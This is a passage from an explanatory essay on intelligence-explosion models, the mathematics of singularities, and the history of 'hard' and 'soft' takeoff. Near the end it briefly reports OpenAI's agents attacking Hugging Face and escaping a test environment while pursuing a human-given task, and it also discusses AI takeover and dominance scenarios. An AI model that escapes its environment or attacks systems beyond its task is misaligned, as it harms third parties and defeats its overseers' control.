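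The analogy with a nuclear chain reaction does not extend to control rods. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out, whereas a capable AI may look for ways around an obstacle, as firms do. He therefore considers the problem closer to economics than to physics.

### Software that improves itself on fixed hardware

Researchers have since used economic models to study whether software improvements could sustain themselves without new chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that can do all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. A company could use the computing power that trained a leading model to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years millions. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency, the amount of useful work from a given amount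 of computing, doubles about every six months, and they guess that adding so many AI researchers might cut this to a month or two.

Eth and Davidson describe a model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles software efficiency, so the same chips can then run twice as many researchers. What happens next depends on whether ideas become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.

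| Doubling | Papers needed, fizzle | Time taken | Papers needed, explosion | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 researcher to 2 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| From 2 to 4 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| From 4 to 8 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the previous one, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them. In the explosion, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so the doublings speed up and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

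Eth and Davidson summarise this balance with research returns, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They also count an improvement in capability as a doubling if it raises the AI systems' output as much as doubling their efficiency would. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so the doubling takes less time. In the growth equation, p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.

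Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days, and the formula reaches infinity after about 81 days. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

A slowing process can also start very fast. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would produce roughly five years' worth of progress at the current rate. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how fast it is also depends on the initial doubling time.

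The threshold at r = 1 therefore differs from the one at k = 1. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, whereas software in this model keeps improving at any r above zero, however slowly. A chain reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, as software does at r = 1. When r is above 1, software grows hyperbolically, which a bomb never does at constant k. Both "fizzle" and "explosion" mean something faster in this model than in nuclear physics.

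### Estimates of research returns

People already do AI research, so economists can estimate r before AI takes over the work. The simplest method divides the doubling time of cumulative research input by the doubling time of efficiency. Image-recognition programs doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If cumulative research input had doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 1.4. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached the same central estimate with a more careful statistical analysis and also estimated r for several other kinds of software.

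| Software | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. Its uncertainty range, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. Epoch measured research input by counting how many people published papers, which doesn't account for how good the researchers were. It also measured how efficiently a program can be trained, while the model above depends on how efficiently it runs. Eth and Davidson report a preliminary finding that r is at least as high for large language models.

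They then raise their estimate because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning or better tools, and the possibility that new abilities may matter more than efficiency. Accounting for each might double r. Their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4, though the adjustments are much less certain than the measurements.

Their estimate of r also cannot hold forever, because r would fall to zero as software approached the best that a given set of chips could run. Eth and Davidson think this limit may be far away. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations before adulthood, and by early 2025 the largest training runs used close to a hundred times as many. If future systems need even more computation to match people, software should have much room to improve.

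The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain. It argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would help more.

### Whether chips would hold it back

Another weakness of the historical estimates is that they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly and researchers used much of it to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. At r = 2, each doubling would take 29 per cent less time than the one before. At r = 0.5, the growth exponent p is 0 and software efficiency improves linearly.

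Economists would ask how far research labour can replace computing power. More labour can make up for scarce chips if good researchers learn from one well-designed experiment what others learn from ten. But if every promising idea needs a test on a very large model, the supply of chips limits how many ideas researchers can test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that researchers have argued heatedly over this.

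Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect workarounds for limited computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train it. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need less computing, such as better prompts.

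However, efficiency gains may not free up compute if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. A laptop could eventually run an experiment with a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but the results might reveal little about a system many generations later. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this possibility, which affects r directly because the size of useful experiments determines how many of them a fixed stock of chips can run.

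The other obstacle is the generation time, since training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think that AI systems might shorten this by making training more efficient. Training time probably has a minimum, though, and Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Even so, a loop that takes a month can run twelve times in a year, which could bring large changes if each run produced a large gain.

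### Speed of thought and size of the blast

The word "explosion" also suggests destruction. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) objects that the nuclear comparison creates "an inaccurate mental picture" of massive, disruptive change in the world. The speed of an intelligence explosion is the rate at which the AI systems' intelligence rises, and people might see the world change much more slowly. Unlike a bomb, which heats and crushes whatever is nearby, an intelligent system can choose what to do and when.

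Sarma argues that a fast explosion would be less disruptive than a slow one, provided that the systems have goals compatible with human values. More intelligent systems would act with more information and better judgement, and a fast explosion would shorten the period in which systems could cause large changes but would handle them badly.

The distinction between intelligence and its effects is sound, but the preference for speed depends heavily on the system's goals being right. Sarma himself notes that a gradual transition might give people time to intervene if the early systems had serious design flaws, so people who are unsure about the goals have a reason to prefer it. Competing systems owned by several companies or governments could also cause disruption, even if each did exactly what its owner wanted.

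### Losses on each pass

Other critics doubt that the reaction would sustain itself. Lambert gives three conditions for runaway self-improvement. Models must be able to keep building better models, each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three.

One source of friction is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error rate on a test. The best researchers combine many ideas and pursue several aims at once, and a model with a lower error rate is not always more useful. Lambert recalls that "AutoML", software meant to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022 but never changed his job.

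Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents' work also overlaps, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which implies that if a tenth of a job cannot be shared out, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. People would also remain in charge of resources, since a company is unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of chips entirely on their own.

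However, a chain reaction can keep growing despite heavy losses. Each fission in Fermi's pile released about 2.4 neutrons, and nearly three-fifths of them escaped or were absorbed without splitting another nucleus, yet k was above 1. Similarly, if r would be 1.4 without extra friction, losing a quarter of it leaves 1.05, so the loop still accelerates, but losing a third leaves 0.93, so it slows down. Lambert does not estimate how large the losses would be.

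The historical estimates of r also already reflect considerable inefficiency, because human researchers duplicate one another's work, choose the wrong aims and compete for chips. Lambert's objections therefore lower r only if AI researchers would suffer more from these problems than people have. He has reason to expect more duplication, since the agents think alike. Eth and Davidson expect less, because copies of an AI system could share what they know more easily than people can.

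They disagree less about Amdahl's law than they seem to. The law sets a firm limit on the overall speedup as long as people have to do part of the work, but Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI can do all of it. Their argument would still have to account for experiments that take a fixed amount of time, whether people or AI design them.

Lambert's strongest point is that the losses grow as companies add more agents and computing power. In that case r would fall as the loop ran, and a process that began above the threshold could drop below it, much as k does when a bomb's core expands. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. For software on fixed hardware, r = 0.5 gives linear progress, and this value is at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range once they allow for limited computing power.

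## Singularities and event horizons

When research returns are above 1, the model of self-improving software reaches infinity on a calculable date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density, and futurists have borrowed from both. The mathematical analogy describes the speed of progress, and people can compare its formula with data. The black hole analogy includes an event horizon, which suggests that people cannot see what lies ahead or cannot turn back.

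### The population that was due to become infinite

In 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had taken 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts, and found that it grew faster than an exponential. Their formula was

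N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population in billions and t is the year. The bracket is the number of years left, and N becomes infinite when it reaches zero, 0.87 of the way through 2026. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke.

Because the exponent is close to 1, the population in this formula doubles roughly every time the remaining years halve. The first doubling after 1960 should take about 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8. This is the growth equation with p close to 2, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that human populations could grow faster than exponentially because people communicate, cooperate and form groups.

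| Year | Formula, billions | United Nations estimate, billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted, and in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections. In the mid-1990s the population fell below the formula's predictions. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) lists the usual reasons, including city life and better access to education. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly by 2100, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do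 mundo* (2026).

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people. Canal 26 describes the date as the limit of the model and says the paper also argued that societies could change course by having fewer children. They did, though mostly through families' private decisions.

Even with unlimited food and land, the formula could not have held to the end. In its last year the population would have had to double within months, then within days, but a pregnancy takes nine months and a baby needs well over a decade to become a parent. These limits show that the formula had to fail, but the data it had fitted, many centuries of rough estimates and then thirty years of new figures, did not show when.

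### Four years of doublings

Machines might reproduce faster. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out what would happen if machines took over the research behind Moore's law. In his example, which Ord retells, computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems then do all the research needed for the next doubling. Because they run on the faster computers, they work twice as fast and finish in one year. The doubling after that takes six months.

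| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The doubling times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. As with von Foerster's population, p is 2.

The table also shows where the example stops being believable. During the 21st doubling, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a faster generation of chips in one minute. Ord adds that sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more researchers and money, and that physics limits how fast a chip can be.

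The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity does not require machines to double in speed with each generation. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth works n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2 years, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years, so there is still a singularity. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, the times are 2 years, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. A thousand generations take about 15 years and a million take about 29. The total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations cannot fit into a finite time.

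### When a curve reaches infinity

Ord set out to find exactly what separates growth that reaches infinity from growth that is merely very fast. He begins with a more general growth equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress can depend on the level A in any way at all. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level A₀ gives

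t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, since otherwise A would stop growing.

This example uses the earlier pace, c = 0.1 a year, and starts at A = 1. If f(A) = 0.1A², A takes 9.99 years to grow from 1 to 1,000 and another 0.01 years, less than four days, to reach infinity. If f(A) = 0.1A, which is exponential growth, A takes 69 years to reach 1,000 and another 69 for every further thousandfold increase, so the total time to infinity is infinite and no singularity occurs.

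Some functions lie between these two. Ord's main example is f(A) = cA log A, where log is the natural logarithm. With c = 0.1, A is squared every 6.9 years. If A starts at 10, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This double-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Henry Adams's "formula of squares" described the same kind of growth, with one squaring per century.

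Ray Kurzweil proposed this equation in 2003, in a discussion with Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, because it avoids infinity. He found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, but he did not expect a mathematical singularity.

Double-exponential growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one learns a little from the others, so that each contributes in proportion to log A. Ord grants that this requires narrow conditions. If each contributes in proportion to (log A)² instead, the singularity returns. The plain growth equation, dA/dt = cA^p, can't produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, because any p above 1 gives a singularity. Economists who use that equation can easily treat "faster than exponential" and "reaches infinity"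 as the same thing.

Ord begins the larger part of his argument by observing that a feedback loop takes time. An AI system has to finish its successor before the successor can start work. Suppose every trip round the loop takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the yearly values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The smooth version of this equation, with c = 1, reaches infinity after one year, but the version with yearly steps never does, because only a finite number of loops can end before any given date and each one adds a finite amount, however large.

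So the loops have to get shorter. If Tₙ is the length of the nth loop, Ord proves that a singularity occurs when two conditions hold together, and never otherwise:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover half the remaining distance again and again.
- A grows past every limit as the loops continue. The gains may shrink as long as their total is infinite.

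Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. If their loop times are measured in years, the one without a singularity grows much faster for almost the whole time before the other reaches its singularity. In the first process, the loops take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each loop multiplies A by 2^A. The loop times have no finite total, so there is no singularity. But if A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after three loops, and after the fourth, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. In the second process, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The loop times add up to about 100.6 years, so there is a singularity, but one year before it, A has reached only about 460.

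Someone living through the first process would see far more happen than someone living through the first 99 years of the second. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much the process it describes would change the world.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI research range from seconds (rewriting the software around a model) to months (training a new model) to decades (developing a new way of printing chips). The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. If loops have a minimum length but each proportional gain can still be larger than the last, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. He concludes that this kind of growth "is the default", although it looks like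 a curiosity in the smooth equations.

Growth can still become very fast when doubling times have a minimum. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years and make computers 32 times faster. After that, speed doubles every month, so it grows 4,096-fold each year. Ord expects a process of this general shape, with exponential growth at a human pace, then acceleration as AI takes over the work, then faster exponential growth at a machine pace, and finally a plateau. He points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

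His result also weakens any claim to have spotted a singularity coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, many people would call the growth hyperbolic. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would multiply about 310 times in a year and still never reach infinity. Both of Ord's tests depend on the whole future of the process, so no stretch of data can settle whether a singularity is coming. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loops are getting shorter and how quickly.

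### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology before von Foerster's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity in the history of the race" that would end human affairs as we know them.

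In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes close to every possible value instead of simply growing. Von Neumann certainly knew the term, but one remembered sentence isn't enough to tell whether he meant it in this technical sense.

Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, introduced the black hole analogy in a 1983 magazine essay. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A decade later, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam and noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He wrote that such intelligence might come from computers, networks,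 close links between people and machines, or biology.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that futurists took the term "singularity" from black holes, not mathematics. That is right for Vinge but doubtful for von Neumann, since physicists did not adopt the name "black hole" until the late 1960s.

Vinge chose the image partly because of his work as a science fiction writer. He said that writers who tried to work out the consequences of technology step by step found an "opaque wall across the future". They could once place unimaginable things millions of years away, but now their extrapolations led to such things in the near future. He described the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models.

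Vinge also compared the approach of the singularity to the shock wave that forms as air reaches a critical speed. Engineers of the 1930s had a simple theory in which the pressures on a wing grow in proportion to 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At M = 1 the formula gives infinity, yet Chuck Yeager flew through that speed in 1947 and landed safely. Engineers did have to discard the old model, as Vinge would have expected, but they already had another theory for speeds above that of sound. Although Vinge did not draw this conclusion, the analogy suggests that a singularity can be a fault in the model and that the world beyond it may still be open to study.

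Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Many later writers avoided giving dates. Vinge also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did level off around then, but chip makers kept adding components and total computing power kept rising, so this test did not count against him.

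Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. His singularity is a period of very rapid change, which fits his double-exponential curve. Such a curve has no special date, so the choice of 2045 has to come from a judgement about how much computing power is enough to transform human life.

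### Critics of the opaque wall

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, mostly from people interested in the far future. Several of them accepted that machines would surpass people but rejected Vinge's claim that we can't predict what would happen after that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could be true and the third false. Bostrom thought the third was a very strong claim with an awkward consequence. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to improve it, because they could not tell which present actions would help. He expected the values of a superintelligence's makers to be a useful guide to its behaviour, unless they made a serious mistake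 in building it.

Hanson's comment also criticised the mechanism. He suspected that many readers pictured an engineer that makes itself 1 per cent smarter, then does so repeatedly, with each step equally hard but completed faster than the last. If the first step took a month, the infinite series would take 101 months. This is Solomonoff's sum with smaller steps, and it assumes that every step is equally hard. Hanson listed cases in which that assumption failed. Teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so later schooling adds less. Computers had made chip engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder.

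He also denied that each level of intelligence is incomprehensible to the one below. Goldfish cannot understand people, he argued, because they lack people's ability to think abstractly. He saw no sharp horizon ahead, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He complained that the image of the wall had stopped many capable people from thinking about what might lie behind it.

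The shortest comment was the mathematical point that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. This is true only if the resistance grows faster than the feedback. If A starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = 0.1A², it reaches infinity after 10 years. Subtracting 0.05A only delays this to about 13.9 years, while subtracting 0.001A³ stops the growth at A = 100. Critics who point to friction in AI research therefore need to say how it changes as the systems improve. One answer came from Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" and argued that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and companies.

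Alexander Chislenko noticed that people had plotted population until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He suspected that the quantities that attract the most attention are often just about to peak. Von Foerster's curve fits this pattern well, since the population growth rate peaked within a few years of the 1960 paper. Computing power has so far been a poor fit, as it has grown enormously since 1998.

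### Past the event horizon

Futurists have used two properties of the event horizon, which Eden explains: nobody outside can see what happens within it, and nothing that crosses it comes back. In a black hole, both follow from the fact that even light cannot get out. Technology has no such fact linking them, so anyone who calls AI an event horizon has to argue for each property separately. Next year's share prices, for example, are hard to foresee, but investors can sell what they bought. The melting of an ice sheet is easier to foresee but impossible to undo on any human timescale.

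Vinge and his readers mostly used the black hole analogy to express a limit on how far ahead people can see. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, worried that if people treat the coming decades as unknowable, haste turns from a vice into a virtue. He also described a traveller whom the black hole's gravity stretches "like taffy", and feared that society might be pulled apart in the same way, with some people at the leading edge of technology and others unable to follow.

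The more recent statements are about the point of no return. On February 23, 2025, Elon Musk wrote, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Less than four months later, Altman wrote that humanity was past it. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes both men. Klainerman, a mathematician who has spent years on the stability of black holes, objects to the claim about AI rather than to the physics. He takes crossing the horizon to mean building a system that can improve itself without people, and he denies that anyone has built one.

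As evidence, Klainerman lists the few systems that come closest. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, but used a learning method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own programming tools and tests the changes, some of which make it better at further rewriting. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. In each case, people set the goals and the tests. Klainerman compares this with attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals. Over seventy years, chemists have produced many of the parts, but reactions that work alone can interfere with one another when combined, and nobody has assembled a cell that sustains itself.

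Klainerman also asks what score a machine could maximise to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. This is a good question about whether AI can match the greatest human thinkers, but a weaker objection to a period of very fast progress, because software can become thousands of times more efficient through the kind of measurable gains he agrees machines are good at. He reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that it released hundreds more manuscripts the next month. Altman had predicted in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find "novel insights". Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but doubts how much understanding they add.

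Klainerman and Altman may also mean different things by the horizon. Altman never claimed that AI already improves itself unaided. Even if machines do not yet do this, it may already be too late to prevent it. A traveller falling into a black hole likewise crosses the horizon before reaching the singularity. In the giant black hole in the galaxy M87, the fall from the horizon to the centre takes about twelve hours.

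According to general relativity, a person falling into a large black hole notices nothing special at the horizon, which bears directly on Altman's claim. Some physicists suspect that quantum effects would change this. The stretching that Brand describes depends on how much more strongly gravity pulls at the feet than at the head. At the horizon of a black hole with ten times the sun's mass, the difference would be about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, and nobody would get that far alive. At the horizon of the black hole in the middle of the Milky Way, which is over four million times as heavy as the sun, it would be about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity.

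The first mathematical description of a black hole, published by Karl Schwarzschild in 1916, has a singularity at the horizon as well as at the centre. Ord recounts that physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came only from Schwarzschild's choice of coordinates. Lines of longitude similarly all meet at the North Pole, although the ground there is ordinary.

The analogy helps Altman in one way, because crossing a large black hole's horizon feels normal, so the fact that life felt normal in 2025 doesn't refute him. He writes that the approach of superintelligence has been "much less weird" than it seems it should be, and he expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

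The same fact weakens Altman's claim more than it supports it, because if crossing feels like nothing, then nothing people experienced in 2025 could show that they had crossed. Physicists cannot detect an event horizon with any local instrument, because its position depends on whether light will ever escape, which depends on what happens later. For example, if a vast shell of matter were collapsing towards the Earth from every side, the horizon could pass through the planet before any of the matter arrived. Physicists locate a horizon by calculation, using the masses involved and a well-tested law. Altman offers no equivalent of either, so readers cannot check his claim about where the horizon was.

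His appeal to relativity is also mistaken. He writes, "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit", meaning that change looks steep from a distance and gentle to those living through it. Near a black hole, however, a falling traveller appears to a distant observer to creep towards the horizon and fade without ever crossing it, while by the traveller's own watch the crossing is soon over.

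Published research and downloadable models are the best candidates for something in AI that people cannot undo, since nobody can recall every copy. They make it hard to return to a world without today's AI, but they do not make superintelligence unavoidable, because building it would still take new training runs, which companies have shown they can postpone.

By July 2026 both men had made stronger claims. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said in a podcast, and Musk wrote much the same in response to a post about recent advances, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put the claim to Brian Jackson, a technology analyst. Jackson agreed that escaping a test environment would be part of a singularity. But he said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas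 these agents were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

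## Hard, soft, fast and slow takeoff in AI

When Altman wrote in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", futurists and AI researchers had been arguing about the word "takeoff" for almost thirty years. They use it to mean AI's rise from roughly human level to far beyond it, but disagree about where the rise starts, where it ends and what would make it fast.

### Where the terms came from

The earliest known uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" are in the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea of the singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed in September on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

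In his answers, Vinge expected the transition to be extremely fast, but he thought a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one. He worried especially about a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states spying on each other's programmes and taking ever bigger risks in the final hours. He defined neither term, so other people may already have been using them. In a message of September 16, Vinge (1998) listed three possibilities: no singularity, a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. He thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff" from networks of many small computers. He considered no singularity the second most likely, because programmers would fail to manage complexity.

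Four days earlier, Yudkowsky (1998) had written on the same list that improving human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time". That loop has two stages, in which people improve the technology and it then improves them. An AI that improves itself needs only one. In May, another member, Clemmensen (1998), had drawn a similar contrast between a "spike" and a "swell", which differed in both speed and the number of people involved. The spike was instantaneous and began with one person or a few. The swell, which he attributed to Anders Sandberg, took perhaps a decade and began with much of the research community or the whole of society.

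Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, later defined a hard takeoff as a mind going from human level or below to superintelligence within days or hours. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested it would take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning signs. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, which leaves people no time to plan. A soft takeoff, he said, would last years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

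None of these texts mentions Rostow, and no source seems to link the AI terms to him. An indirect influence is possible, because Hanson's invitees included the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, who would have known Rostow's term. The adjectives "hard" and "soft" are more difficult to explain, because pilots and economists usually apply them to landings. Vinge may have borrowed them from that usage, but he did not say so.

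### Templeton's better word

The software entrepreneur Brad Templeton proposed "The Takeoff" as a name for the whole event in *Better word than "singularity"* (2008). He complained that "singularity" confuses people who know mathematics, because nothing in Vinge's version becomes infinite, and means nothing to everyone else. Vinge had already said in 1998 that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

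Templeton thought most people would understand "takeoff" as sudden acceleration off the ground into a new realm, and people interested in the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He rejected another candidate, "the spike", because a spike comes back down, but did not mention that an aircraft does too. In the comments under his post, he worried that "takeoff" was too mild a word for an upheaval that would leave people unable to understand the world even if somebody explained it to them.

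As the word spread, its meaning shifted. The older LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines takeoff as a point in the future at which AI becomes considerably powerful. The Alignment Forum entry defines it as a process that starts at a threshold such as human level and ends when the AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. "Fast" and "slow" make sense only on the second definition, because a point in time has no speed.

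### One project or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to get far ahead of all others within weeks or hours. In his *Hard Takeoff*, the decisive moment comes when an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. The process would end with a system far more intelligent than anything else, which could quickly develop technology that would take people decades.

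He gave several reasons for expecting such a leap. The AI might find large resources that nobody was using well, such as computers connected to the internet. Small changes can also have large effects on intelligence, as the small genetic difference between chimpanzees and people suggests. Finally, he argued that when a system's improvements make it better at improving itself, progress would stall or run away unless returns diminished at just the right rate to keep the takeoff gradual.

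The growth equation only partly supports this last argument. Growth neither stops nor runs away across a wide range of growth exponents, from p = 0 to p = 1. Yudkowsky could reply that such growth may still be extremely fast by human standards if the constant c is large enough.

Hanson began his side of the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its own tools to make better tools until it dominates the economy. He compared this plan with the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that a team using its own inventions would improve them faster and faster. Instead, the inventions spread through the industry, and his team did not pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that the example left out the crucial step, because a mouse does not change its user's brain.

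Hanson also expected very fast growth eventually. He thought computer emulations of human brains might let the world economy double every month or so, but that many firms would share in the growth by trading with and copying one another. In his account, takeoff starts when growth speeds up across the whole economy, and it has no particular end.

Suppose a project has a millionth of the world's total capability, and its capability doubles every month while everyone else's stays the same. After 20 months, it overtakes everyone else combined. If ideas and tools instead spread so that everyone's capability doubles every month, the project still has a millionth of the total after 20 months, although the total has grown a millionfold. The project grows equally fast in both cases, but it could dominate the world only in the first.

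Writers often link the question of whether takeoff will be hard or soft to the question of whether it will produce a single winner. In *Plan B for strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) arranges the future of AI as six nested questions, and he raises the question of whether a global hegemon will emerge only for a soft takeoff. That order makes sense if a hard takeoff already implies a single winner, but Hanson's fast-growing economy has no such winner. Yudkowsky's position has also changed. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary human improvements to AI may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement gets going.

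### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

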